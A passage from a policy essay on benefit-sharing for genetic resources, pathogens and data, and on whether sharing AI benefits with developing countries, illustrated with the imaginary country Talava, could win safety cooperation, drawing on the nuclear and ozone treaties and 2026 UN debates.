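That was 12 years after the original claim, but the levy works because it is hard to avoid. Rooibos grows commercially in only one part of South Africa, so tea companies cannot buy it elsewhere. A few processors handle most of the crop, and every sale leaves a record.

### Permits, money and research

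Few agreements have these advantages. By early 2026 governments had issued about 6,300 international certificates. India had issued more than half of these, and only about a quarter of the Protocol's members had issued any. Many certificates cover academic research that will never earn money. Nobody publishes a worldwide total of payments, but India appears to have collected tens of millions of dollars since 2017, which is a few cents per Indian. Providers have also received training, equipment and joint research projects, which may be worth more to them than the royalties.

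The rules have made some research harder. In a 2018 article in *Science*, K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues, supported by more than 170 other scientists, complained that national laws treated biologists who catalogue species as if they were prospecting for drugs. A botanist with no product to sell might wait months for a permit or decide to work in another country. The rules also hinder the provider country's own scientists, who need foreign colleagues to help identify what they find.

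A company can also avoid the whole procedure by using an organism's genetic sequence instead of a physical sample. Once a researcher has published the sequence, anyone can download it free from a public database and order a synthetic copy of a gene. Edward Hammond, writing for Third World Network in 2019, traced an Ebola treatment from the American company Regeneron to a virus from Guinea whose sequence was available online. Regeneron did not need Guinea's permission because it could work without a sample from the country. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a paper from the London School of Economics, observes that open databases are essential to science but have let companies profit without any obligation to share the returns.

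### The Cali Fund

Governments responded by creating the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Companies can pay into it without tracing which sequences they used or where each came from. Its founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), suggests that companies pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. The rates apply to companies that use sequence data, directly or indirectly, and exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The sectors it lists include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to genetic data. Where appropriate, at least half the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities.

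Payment is voluntary. The fund's designers mentioned $1 billion a year as a possibility, but it had received $7,085 by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The donors were two British firms, TierraViva AI and Prozomix, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that the fund held $997 at the end of 2025, made up of TierraViva's $1,000 plus $7 in interest, minus a $10 fee.

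A company with $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit would owe $50,000 at either rate, about seven times what the fund has received in total, so large companies have evidently stayed away. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Companies also worry about paying twice, because a provider country might not accept the fund's certificate as proof of payment. The founding decision gives them reason to worry, since it leaves national laws on benefit sharing in force. Ramakrishnan (2024) reports in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* that India won late changes to protect countries' rights over their genetic resources.

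The drug industry objects that the fund is based on a mistaken view of how companies use data to discover medicines. At the biodiversity talks in October 2026, ministers discussed whether a company should pay on its total revenue or only on the products that use sequence data, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*. A charge on total revenue is easy to calculate, but it can cover products that have nothing to do with genetic data. Charging only for products that used the data seems fairer, but someone has to prove which ones did, and the fund was set up to avoid that problem.

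Governments approved all the main texts at those talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft on sequence data kept the suggested rates and left unresolved questions to a working group due to report in 2028. The draft would allow payouts before then only if the fund reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the present pace.

The same draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would divide most of the developing countries' direct share by a biodiversity index and the rest equally or by income. It would not use the origin of the sequences, which the founding decision had suggested as one criterion while noting that the records were often incomplete. Origin would be even harder to establish for the text used to train a chatbot. If it could be established, dividing the money by origin would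 send much of it to English-speaking countries.

### The influenza framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had much more success with flu viruses. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratory network. The government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and feared that Indonesians would not be able to afford the vaccine. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

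Countries now send the network samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use the network are expected to pay a total of $28 million a year, which was about half its running costs when the framework began. They have paid more than $250 million since 2012. At that rate, a little over two hours of payments equals everything the Cali Fund has received. A vaccine maker that receives virus samples also signs a contract with WHO. It might promise to donate 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or to reserve that much at an affordable price.

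Flu viruses keep changing, so manufacturers depend on the laboratories year after year. There are also few enough manufacturers for WHO to negotiate with each one. But the promises to supply vaccine are untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. Governments could still block exports, as India did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

In May 2025 governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend this kind of exchange to other dangerous pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as donations. The agreement cannot take effect until governments settle an annex on how to share pathogens, sequences and the resulting products. They missed their May 2026 deadline and extended the talks for a year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHA79*). Developing countries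 want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to pathogens and sequences, rather than after they have a product.

The African countries' proposal would keep samples and data under national or regional control. A manufacturer would have to accept the data holder's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using the samples or data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Some negotiators think manufacturers will get the sequences anyway. Pakistan answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access. Pakistan's point holds for companies that need reliable data and fear lawsuits, but the proposed controls will not stop a company that already has a copy.

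Manufacturers may also get samples through separate deals between governments. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, has been asking African governments to share samples and data in return for health aid. Zimbabwe rejected an offer worth more than $350 million, partly because it had no guarantee of access to products made from its samples. Other governments signed similar deals, which shows how hard it is for suppliers to refuse such terms as a group.

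Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that governments should impose conditions when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since it cannot hide a vaccine that it wants to sell. He argues that control over pathogens gives weak leverage because companies have other sources and nobody can reliably trace what they used. He adds that tying benefits to data slows the scientific cooperation that a pandemic requires.

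The Brazilian co-chair said the November 2026 talks made considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027.

### What AI companies might pay for

A supplier can rarely charge more than the buyer would spend on the next best source. In the earlier example of the speech model, a 10% share for Talava's national broadcaster came to $5 million a year. Suppose the broadcaster asks another developer for the same amount in return for 5,000 hours of unpublished speech. If the developer could hire Talavans to record and transcribe that much speech for $150 an hour, it would spend $750,000 once, so it would refuse. It might pay the broadcaster somewhat more than $750,000 to save time, but how much it would pay depends little on the value of the finished product.

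| What Talava supplies | Can it refuse? | Can the buyer go elsewhere? | Can anyone trace the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text already online | Hardly, because copies exist | Often, and it may already have a copy | Seldom |
| Unpublished recordings | Yes | Usually, at a cost | Only with a contract and audits |
| Data labelling | Yes, if workers or the government act together | Easily, for simple tasks | Through payrolls, but not in the finished model |
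| Minerals | Yes, at the mine or border | Slowly, if one country dominates supply | By shipment, until smelters mix the ore |
| Data centre sites | Yes, through permits and power connections | Easily before construction, with difficulty afterwards | Yes |

### Language data

Suppliers have the best chance of charging for data they have not yet published. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), by a group of African language researchers, presents a collection of isiXhosa speech with a licence that favours African users. Others have to pay for commercial use, and the money funds more data collection. This arrangement resembles the Nagoya Protocol and has the same weakness, because the owners would struggle to prove that a company had secretly trained on the recordings. Letting developers train only on a computer in Talava would protect the files, but the developer would still leave with a model that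 had learned from them.

Data can sometimes be traced to its suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 titles, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Lawyers could identify the books because the libraries had catalogues. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and many authors in poorer countries had no reason to register theirs. The judge had also ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case does little to support a general claim for payment.

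India has considered an approach closer to Love's. In December 2025 a government panel proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, in return for a share of their worldwide revenue. Authors could not refuse, but they would not have to prove which company had used their work. A central body would collect the money and pass it on. Like the Cali Fund, the scheme would avoid tracing, but payment would be compulsory.

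India can attempt this because it is one of the largest markets for chatbots. If Talavans spend $200 million a year on foreign AI services and the supplier keeps $40 million as profit, a charge of more than $40 million would give the supplier a reason to leave. Even a very low rate on worldwide revenue would reach that amount. Talava would do better to join a common scheme with its neighbours, though the United States might respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital taxes.

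### Data labelling

Companies pay people to label images, rate chatbots' answers and filter out violent material. Training depends on this work, but simple tasks can move to another country within days. Kenyans who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 took home less than $2 an hour. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. If Talavan labellers cost $3.00 an hour and equally good workers elsewhere cost $3.30, a Talavan tax of more than 30 cents an hour would cause the work to move there.

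Workers would have more power if they acted together across borders. In April 2025 unions of content moderators, who do similar work, launched an international alliance in Nairobi to seek common standards from technology companies. A minimum wage in all the main supplying countries would be harder for companies to avoid than one in Kenya alone. But models now do much of the simple labelling, and companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers, who have other well-paid work.

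### Minerals

Unlike data suppliers, a dominant mineral producer can raise prices by cutting exports. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban in October with quotas that allow less than half of its earlier exports for 2026. The price more than doubled during 2025. Selling half as much at twice the price brings in the same money and leaves more cobalt to sell later.

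This had little effect on AI companies, because most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones. Battery makers can also switch to cobalt-free designs, so high prices may reduce demand. Gallium matters more for advanced electronics, but China produces nearly all of it, so the strongest mineral leverage belongs to a frontier AI state. China barred gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce.

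A mineral supplier could ask for AI access instead of a higher price. In December 2025 Congo signed a partnership, linked to a peace agreement with Rwanda, that gave American investors better access to its minerals. Its government had more urgent needs than AI access, and many other mineral exporters would probably choose security or power stations too.

### Sites for data centres

Companies can choose among many countries before they build, so governments often pay to attract data centres instead of charging for them. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. Brazil's temporary measure of September 2025 also offered tax relief, but only to data centre companies that reserved 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invested the equivalent of 2% of their equipment spending in local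 research.

On the earlier figures, a 100-megawatt data centre would hold about 50,000 H100 chips. A 10% share would be 5,000 chips, five times as many as in the cluster Talava might build for itself. Under Brazil's terms, local customers would still have to pay for that capacity, but they would not have to finance the data centre or find enough work to fill it. Talava could ask for part of the capacity free, up to the value of its site's advantage over the next-best one, such as cheap hydroelectric power.

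Talava would have more bargaining power once a company had spent billions of dollars on construction, because the company could not move the building. Companies know this and ask for long contracts with the right to take disputes to foreign courts. They also have to replace their chips about every five years, so a company that felt cheated could let its equipment age and put the new chips somewhere else.

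## Does sharing win safety cooperation? Evidence from the nuclear and ozone treaties

A country with no rare data or minerals to sell can still offer cooperation on safety. For example, Talava, the imaginary country in the examples, could inspect its port for smuggled chips. Governments have tried before to win cooperation by sharing something valuable. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and under the Montreal Protocol, they paid poorer countries to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The ozone treaty worked much better, partly for reasons that would be hard to reproduce with AI.

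### What other countries can contribute

The value of this cooperation depends on whether the United States and China agree to limit dangerous AI. Without an agreement, more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute would be in two countries that were free to race each other, however careful everyone else was. Other countries could still help, and their contributions would probably matter in this order:

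1. Policing chip resale. Training a powerful model takes thousands of chips, so customs officers in a third country can affect what developers elsewhere are able to build. CNAS, the Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. But stopping them mainly protects the American lead, which makes the world safer only if American developers are more careful or use the extra time well.
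2. Reporting incidents. An AI system made in California can do damage anywhere, and a Talavan bank may be the first to notice. Its report would help developers and governments everywhere, including rivals. It would not reveal what goes wrong inside a developer's own laboratory.
3. Refusing to host unregulated developers. Few leading developers will look for a haven while their own governments impose few limits. A refusal matters more for smaller groups, such as one that sells models with the safeguards removed.
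4. Admitting inspectors to data centres. Inspectors in other countries could spot a large training run, but the most dangerous runs would probably take place in the two frontier states.
5. Backing common rules. A vote at the United Nations does not bind a company in California. It would count for more if the countries voting had enough customers between them to make safety a condition of sale.

If the United States and China agreed, inspections would probably become the top priority, because each would worry that the other was training a forbidden model in a third country. Until then, a frontier state will pay only for the help it wants. The United States might pay Talava well to keep chips from reaching China but offer almost nothing for its incident reports.

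### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to inspections. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IV also confirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge if they can, but doesn't specify how much they must share or who pays.

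The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides both nuclear assistance and inspections. Governments founded it in 1957, four years after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* (Brown, 2012) describes its purpose as reducing countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. Its inspectors check that countries account for their nuclear material and don't divert it from civilian facilities to weapons. Its technical cooperation programme helps poorer members with needs such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and reactor safety. Members pay for most of the inspections through compulsory dues, but the main fund for technical cooperation relies on voluntary contributions of roughly €100 million a year, an average of less than €1 million for each of some 150 recipients.

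The offer of civilian technology did persuade some countries to join the NPT. South Korea, which was secretly working on a bomb, ratified the treaty in 1975 after Canada made this a condition of selling it a power reactor. But it kept trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium until the following year, when the United States threatened its reactor financing and their military alliance. North Korea joined in 1985 because the Soviet Union had promised it reactors. The reactors never arrived. North Korea extracted plutonium from its own reactor, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

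These cases suggest that offering technology gets countries to sign a treaty more easily than it gets them to show restraint. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell what Article IV achieved in their case. Others, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, but alliances and threats probably explain more of that success than shared reactor technology does.

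### Whether civilian help spread weapons

Sharing civilian nuclear technology as a reward could also make it easier for countries to break their promise not to build weapons. A civilian programme trains physicists, and its reactors produce plutonium, which reprocessing extracts from the used fuel. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel, or into bomb material if it continues longer. Critics call Article IV a "giant loophole" because a member can acquire both enrichment and reprocessing technology while claiming peaceful aims.

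In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

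The IAEA's own help may have had a similar effect. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the agency's technical cooperation projects, which earlier research had ignored, and found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, from processing uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the same agency gives the help and checks that nobody misuses it.

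Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues published replies to Fuhrmann within a year, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, which complicates all such studies. Researchers can allow for a country's hostile neighbours but not for its secret intentions, so they may mistake an existing ambition for an effect of the help.

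Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. Among countries that did seek weapons, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. He argues that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but also attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies, which can track purchases, infiltrate the programme and watch the scientists. A country with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller thinks fear of proliferation helped prevent it by leading governments to create these obstacles.

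Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation can seriously hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. For example, foreign contacts can give scientists other careers, so the government loses the people a weapons programme would need.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of help. Fuhrmann counts agreements of every type, Brown and Kaplow study fuel-cycle help, and Miller studies nuclear power. A plant that can enrich uranium is a much more direct route to a bomb than a power station that uses imported fuel under inspection. Kroenig's book, which Miller cites, links the spread of weapons to "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enrichment. There is a fairly strong case against sharing fuel-cycle technology but only a weak one against sharing nuclear power.

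Giving a country access to an AI model over the internet is more like building it a power station. The supplier can watch for misuse, and a country whose hospitals rely on the service would lose a lot if the supplier cut it off. Miller's restraints would therefore work on Talava, but they rely on the same dependence that makes Talava wary of foreign suppliers. Giving a government the parameters of the newest model, or enough chips to train one, is more like building it an enrichment plant. The nuclear comparison understates one danger, because a single criminal can misuse a model, whereas only a state can make a nuclear bomb.

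### How the ozone treaty paid

Manufacturers once used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries used most CFCs in the 1980s, but growing demand for refrigerators in China and India could have undone any cuts by rich countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply. It offered them no dedicated fund, and India and China stayed out.

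In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays a developing country's "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of following the treaty. Suppose a Talavan refrigerator factory was going to spend $1 million on new equipment anyway. Equipment that works without CFCs costs $1.6 million, and the new coolant adds $100,000 a year for two years. The fund would pay the extra $800,000 and the factory would pay the $1 million it had already planned to spend, without anyone having to decide who damaged the ozone layer or what Talava deserves.

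Rich countries contribute to the fund according to the scale used for United Nations dues. A committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries runs the fund, and neither group can outvote the other. Donors have paid in about $5 billion since 1991, or roughly $140 million a year. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

The London amendments also protect recipients if the money stops. They state that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving finance and technology. A country that does not receive enough can notify the other members, who must consider the problem before starting any proceedings against it. Donors who break their promise therefore risk losing the cooperation they paid for. The NPT has no similar provision for countries that agree not to build nuclear weapons but do not receive help with reactors.

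### Why India and China joined

The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $40 million if China joined and $40 million if India did. The extra $80 million was about 4 cents per person in the two countries, so the first budget alone can hardly have persuaded them to join. The promise to cover their extra costs in later years was worth much more. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 China agreed to close its CFC production for $150 million and India for $82 million. The fund paid both in instalments as auditors confirmed that output was falling.

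Trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They also banned imports of refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from non-members. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992 and did not draw on the fund. Taiwan, which could not join because it isn't a member of the United Nations, followed the rules anyway to protect its exports. The threat was probably weaker for India and China, which had enormous home markets and then exported few refrigerators. In terms of the earlier condition for joining, the fund covered the cost of compliance and the trade rules made staying outside worse.

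Rich countries also had strong reasons to cut their own use of CFCs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would be worth about $1.4 trillion to Americans even if no other country followed, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the rest of the world took part, they would be worth about $3.6 trillion. The cost was $21 billion. Paying for a Chinese factory to change its equipment was cheap compared with what rich countries stood to gain.

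### Results, and some cheating

Governments have ended about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022, a UN-sponsored scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The fund was only partly responsible, since rich countries had made most of the early cuts themselves, but developing countries could have reversed much of that progress.

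Some factories cheated on the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Air samples had revealed what was missing from official reports, and foreign scientists could take them outside a country's borders without its permission.

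Paying people to stop doing harm can encourage them to do more of it first. The ozone treaty's fund guarded against this by refusing to pay to convert CFC factories built after July 1995. A separate climate scheme had no such protection at first and let factories, mostly in China and India, sell credits for destroying a waste gas. The lawyer Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for cuts that cost less than €100 million. Factories could profit by making more coolant just to destroy the waste gas it produced. A deal that paid countries to close frontier AI programmes would need a similar cut-off date and should cover the cost of closing a programme rather than its value.

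### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Nuclear treaty | Ozone treaty | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can check compliance | Largely, though secret sites may escape | Yes, through records and air samples | For chips and large data centres, but poorly for how people use a model |
| An affordable substitute exists | For power, yes; for security, only an ally's protection | Yes, within a few years | For most everyday uses, but not for winning a race |
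| Outsiders pay a penalty | Usually | Yes | Not for refusing safety duties |
| The gift is safe to give | Partly | Almost entirely | Money and power lines are; the newest models may not be |

A treaty on chips would be easier to enforce than one on what models can do, because an inspector can count containers at Talava's port or chips in a data centre. Nobody has a test comparable to air sampling that would reveal a dangerous model on a hidden computer, and a developer can make an existing model more capable without a large new training run. A chip treaty would become less effective as chips improve, however, because training a given model would take fewer of them.

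Countries like Talava have substitutes. An older model, or a new one with safeguards, can do most of what their clinics and ministries need, just as a refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold. But no cheap substitute would protect China against a rival with the most powerful AI, so China's position is closer to that of a country considering nuclear weapons than a refrigerator maker's.

Governments could use the threat of exclusion to win safety cooperation, but they are not doing so. American chip rules already place heavy burdens on some countries, but these depend on smuggling risk and relations with China, and a country cannot avoid them by adopting strict AI safety rules. Capable Chinese models that anyone can download weaken the threat further. Governments can also drop a strong penalty when other interests matter more. In 2008, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to resume civilian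 nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear bombs and never joined the NPT.

Frontier states can largely choose whether the compensation they offer is dangerous. They could compensate Talava with cash, electricity, training or monitored access, none of which adds much to the risk. But many countries want their own computing capacity, which is harder to monitor. A regional cluster big enough for hospitals and universities but far too small to train frontier models would be a reasonable compromise.

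Port inspections meet most of these conditions because others can check the work, the cost is known, and cash is a safe reward. If 20 countries each spent an extra $40 million a year on inspections like Talava's, a fund that covered this would need $800 million a year. That is nearly six times what the ozone fund has received in an average year, but only 0.5% of Alphabet's 2025 profit before tax.

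Unlike with AI, the leading powers behind both treaties also wanted the rules and needed other countries to join. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT together during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The United States pressed for strong limits on CFCs and accepted them itself.

### The 2026 debate at the United Nations

In 2026, by contrast, the loudest calls for AI safety rules at the United Nations came from countries outside the two frontier states. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly debate in September, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

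Developing countries wanted a part in writing the rules as well as a share of the benefits. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" and objected to their being handed standards they had little part in making. Brazil's President Lula attacked technology companies for running a race without ethical limits. South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung announced a global AI hub that would bring together companies, researchers and development banks to work on problems such as health and food security.

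Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. They asked for mandatory testing before companies release models, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. They wanted this done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The statement supports both safety and access, but doesn't make either a condition of the other.

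President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global system for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said his government would encourage the technology while watching it closely. He dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax", Dunya News reported.

"Chips for Peace" and other arguments for sharing assume that frontier states will want common safety rules and will pay reluctant countries to accept them. At the United Nations the reluctant country was the United States, which is a serious problem for the strategic case for sharing. Kenya already wants testing, so it does not need to be paid to support it, and the American government has little reason to buy support for rules it rejects. China's new AI organisation appears to place no specific safety duties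 on its members. The United States could still pay for narrower help, such as stopping chip smugglers, and a later government might want more.

### The Bridgetown summit

On November 23, 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

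UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to take part, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He had already proposed the global fund for AI skills and equipment. Some of the institutions for this help exist, and EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions 27 centres in a UN-supported network.

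A country needs computers and trained people to test whether a model is safe in its own language, so better incident reports could justify part of the cost of a shared cluster. But the Bridgetown proposals are not yet a bargain like the one made in London in 1990, because they contain no agreed budget for the shared chips, no list of who would pay and no duty that a country must meet as a condition of using them. Governments could add all of these in the coming year, perhaps starting with a fund that covers the extra cost of testing and reporting.

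Some leaders at the summit wanted to put conditions on the companies instead. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers' ability to shut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed requiring companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed that declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The corporate signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

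Macron's idea, like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, is a way for customers to change suppliers' behaviour. It does not require the American government's consent. The European Union might be able to enforce it, because AI companies would lose a great deal by leaving such a large market. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, could not do so alone. Smaller countries that joined a common rule would gain some of Europe's bargaining power, and Europe would have good reason to help them test the models.

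### Whether anyone has made the trade

No government is known to have accepted limits on dangerous AI models in exchange for money, models or compute. A few have made a narrower trade, accepting security conditions in return for access to American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to better protect American technology from diversion as part of an AI partnership with the United States. That November the American government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to an Emirati company and a Saudi one, subject to security and reporting requirements.

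These deals show that a frontier state can get help against chip smuggling by offering compute, but they are weak evidence for anything broader. The United States was mainly trying to keep its chips away from China, and the Gulf states were rich customers that could pay full price. The terms did not require either country to limit what developers could train or to admit international inspectors.

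Malaysia's experience may make other governments cautious. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exports and transfers of American AI chips through its territory. Sixteen months later the United States imposed its own licence requirement on chip sales to Malaysia, citing the risk of smuggling. Malaysian enforcement may have been too weak to deserve better treatment. But before spending $40 million a year on inspecting its port, Talava's government would want a written standard for how much smuggling it had to stop and how many chips it would get in return.
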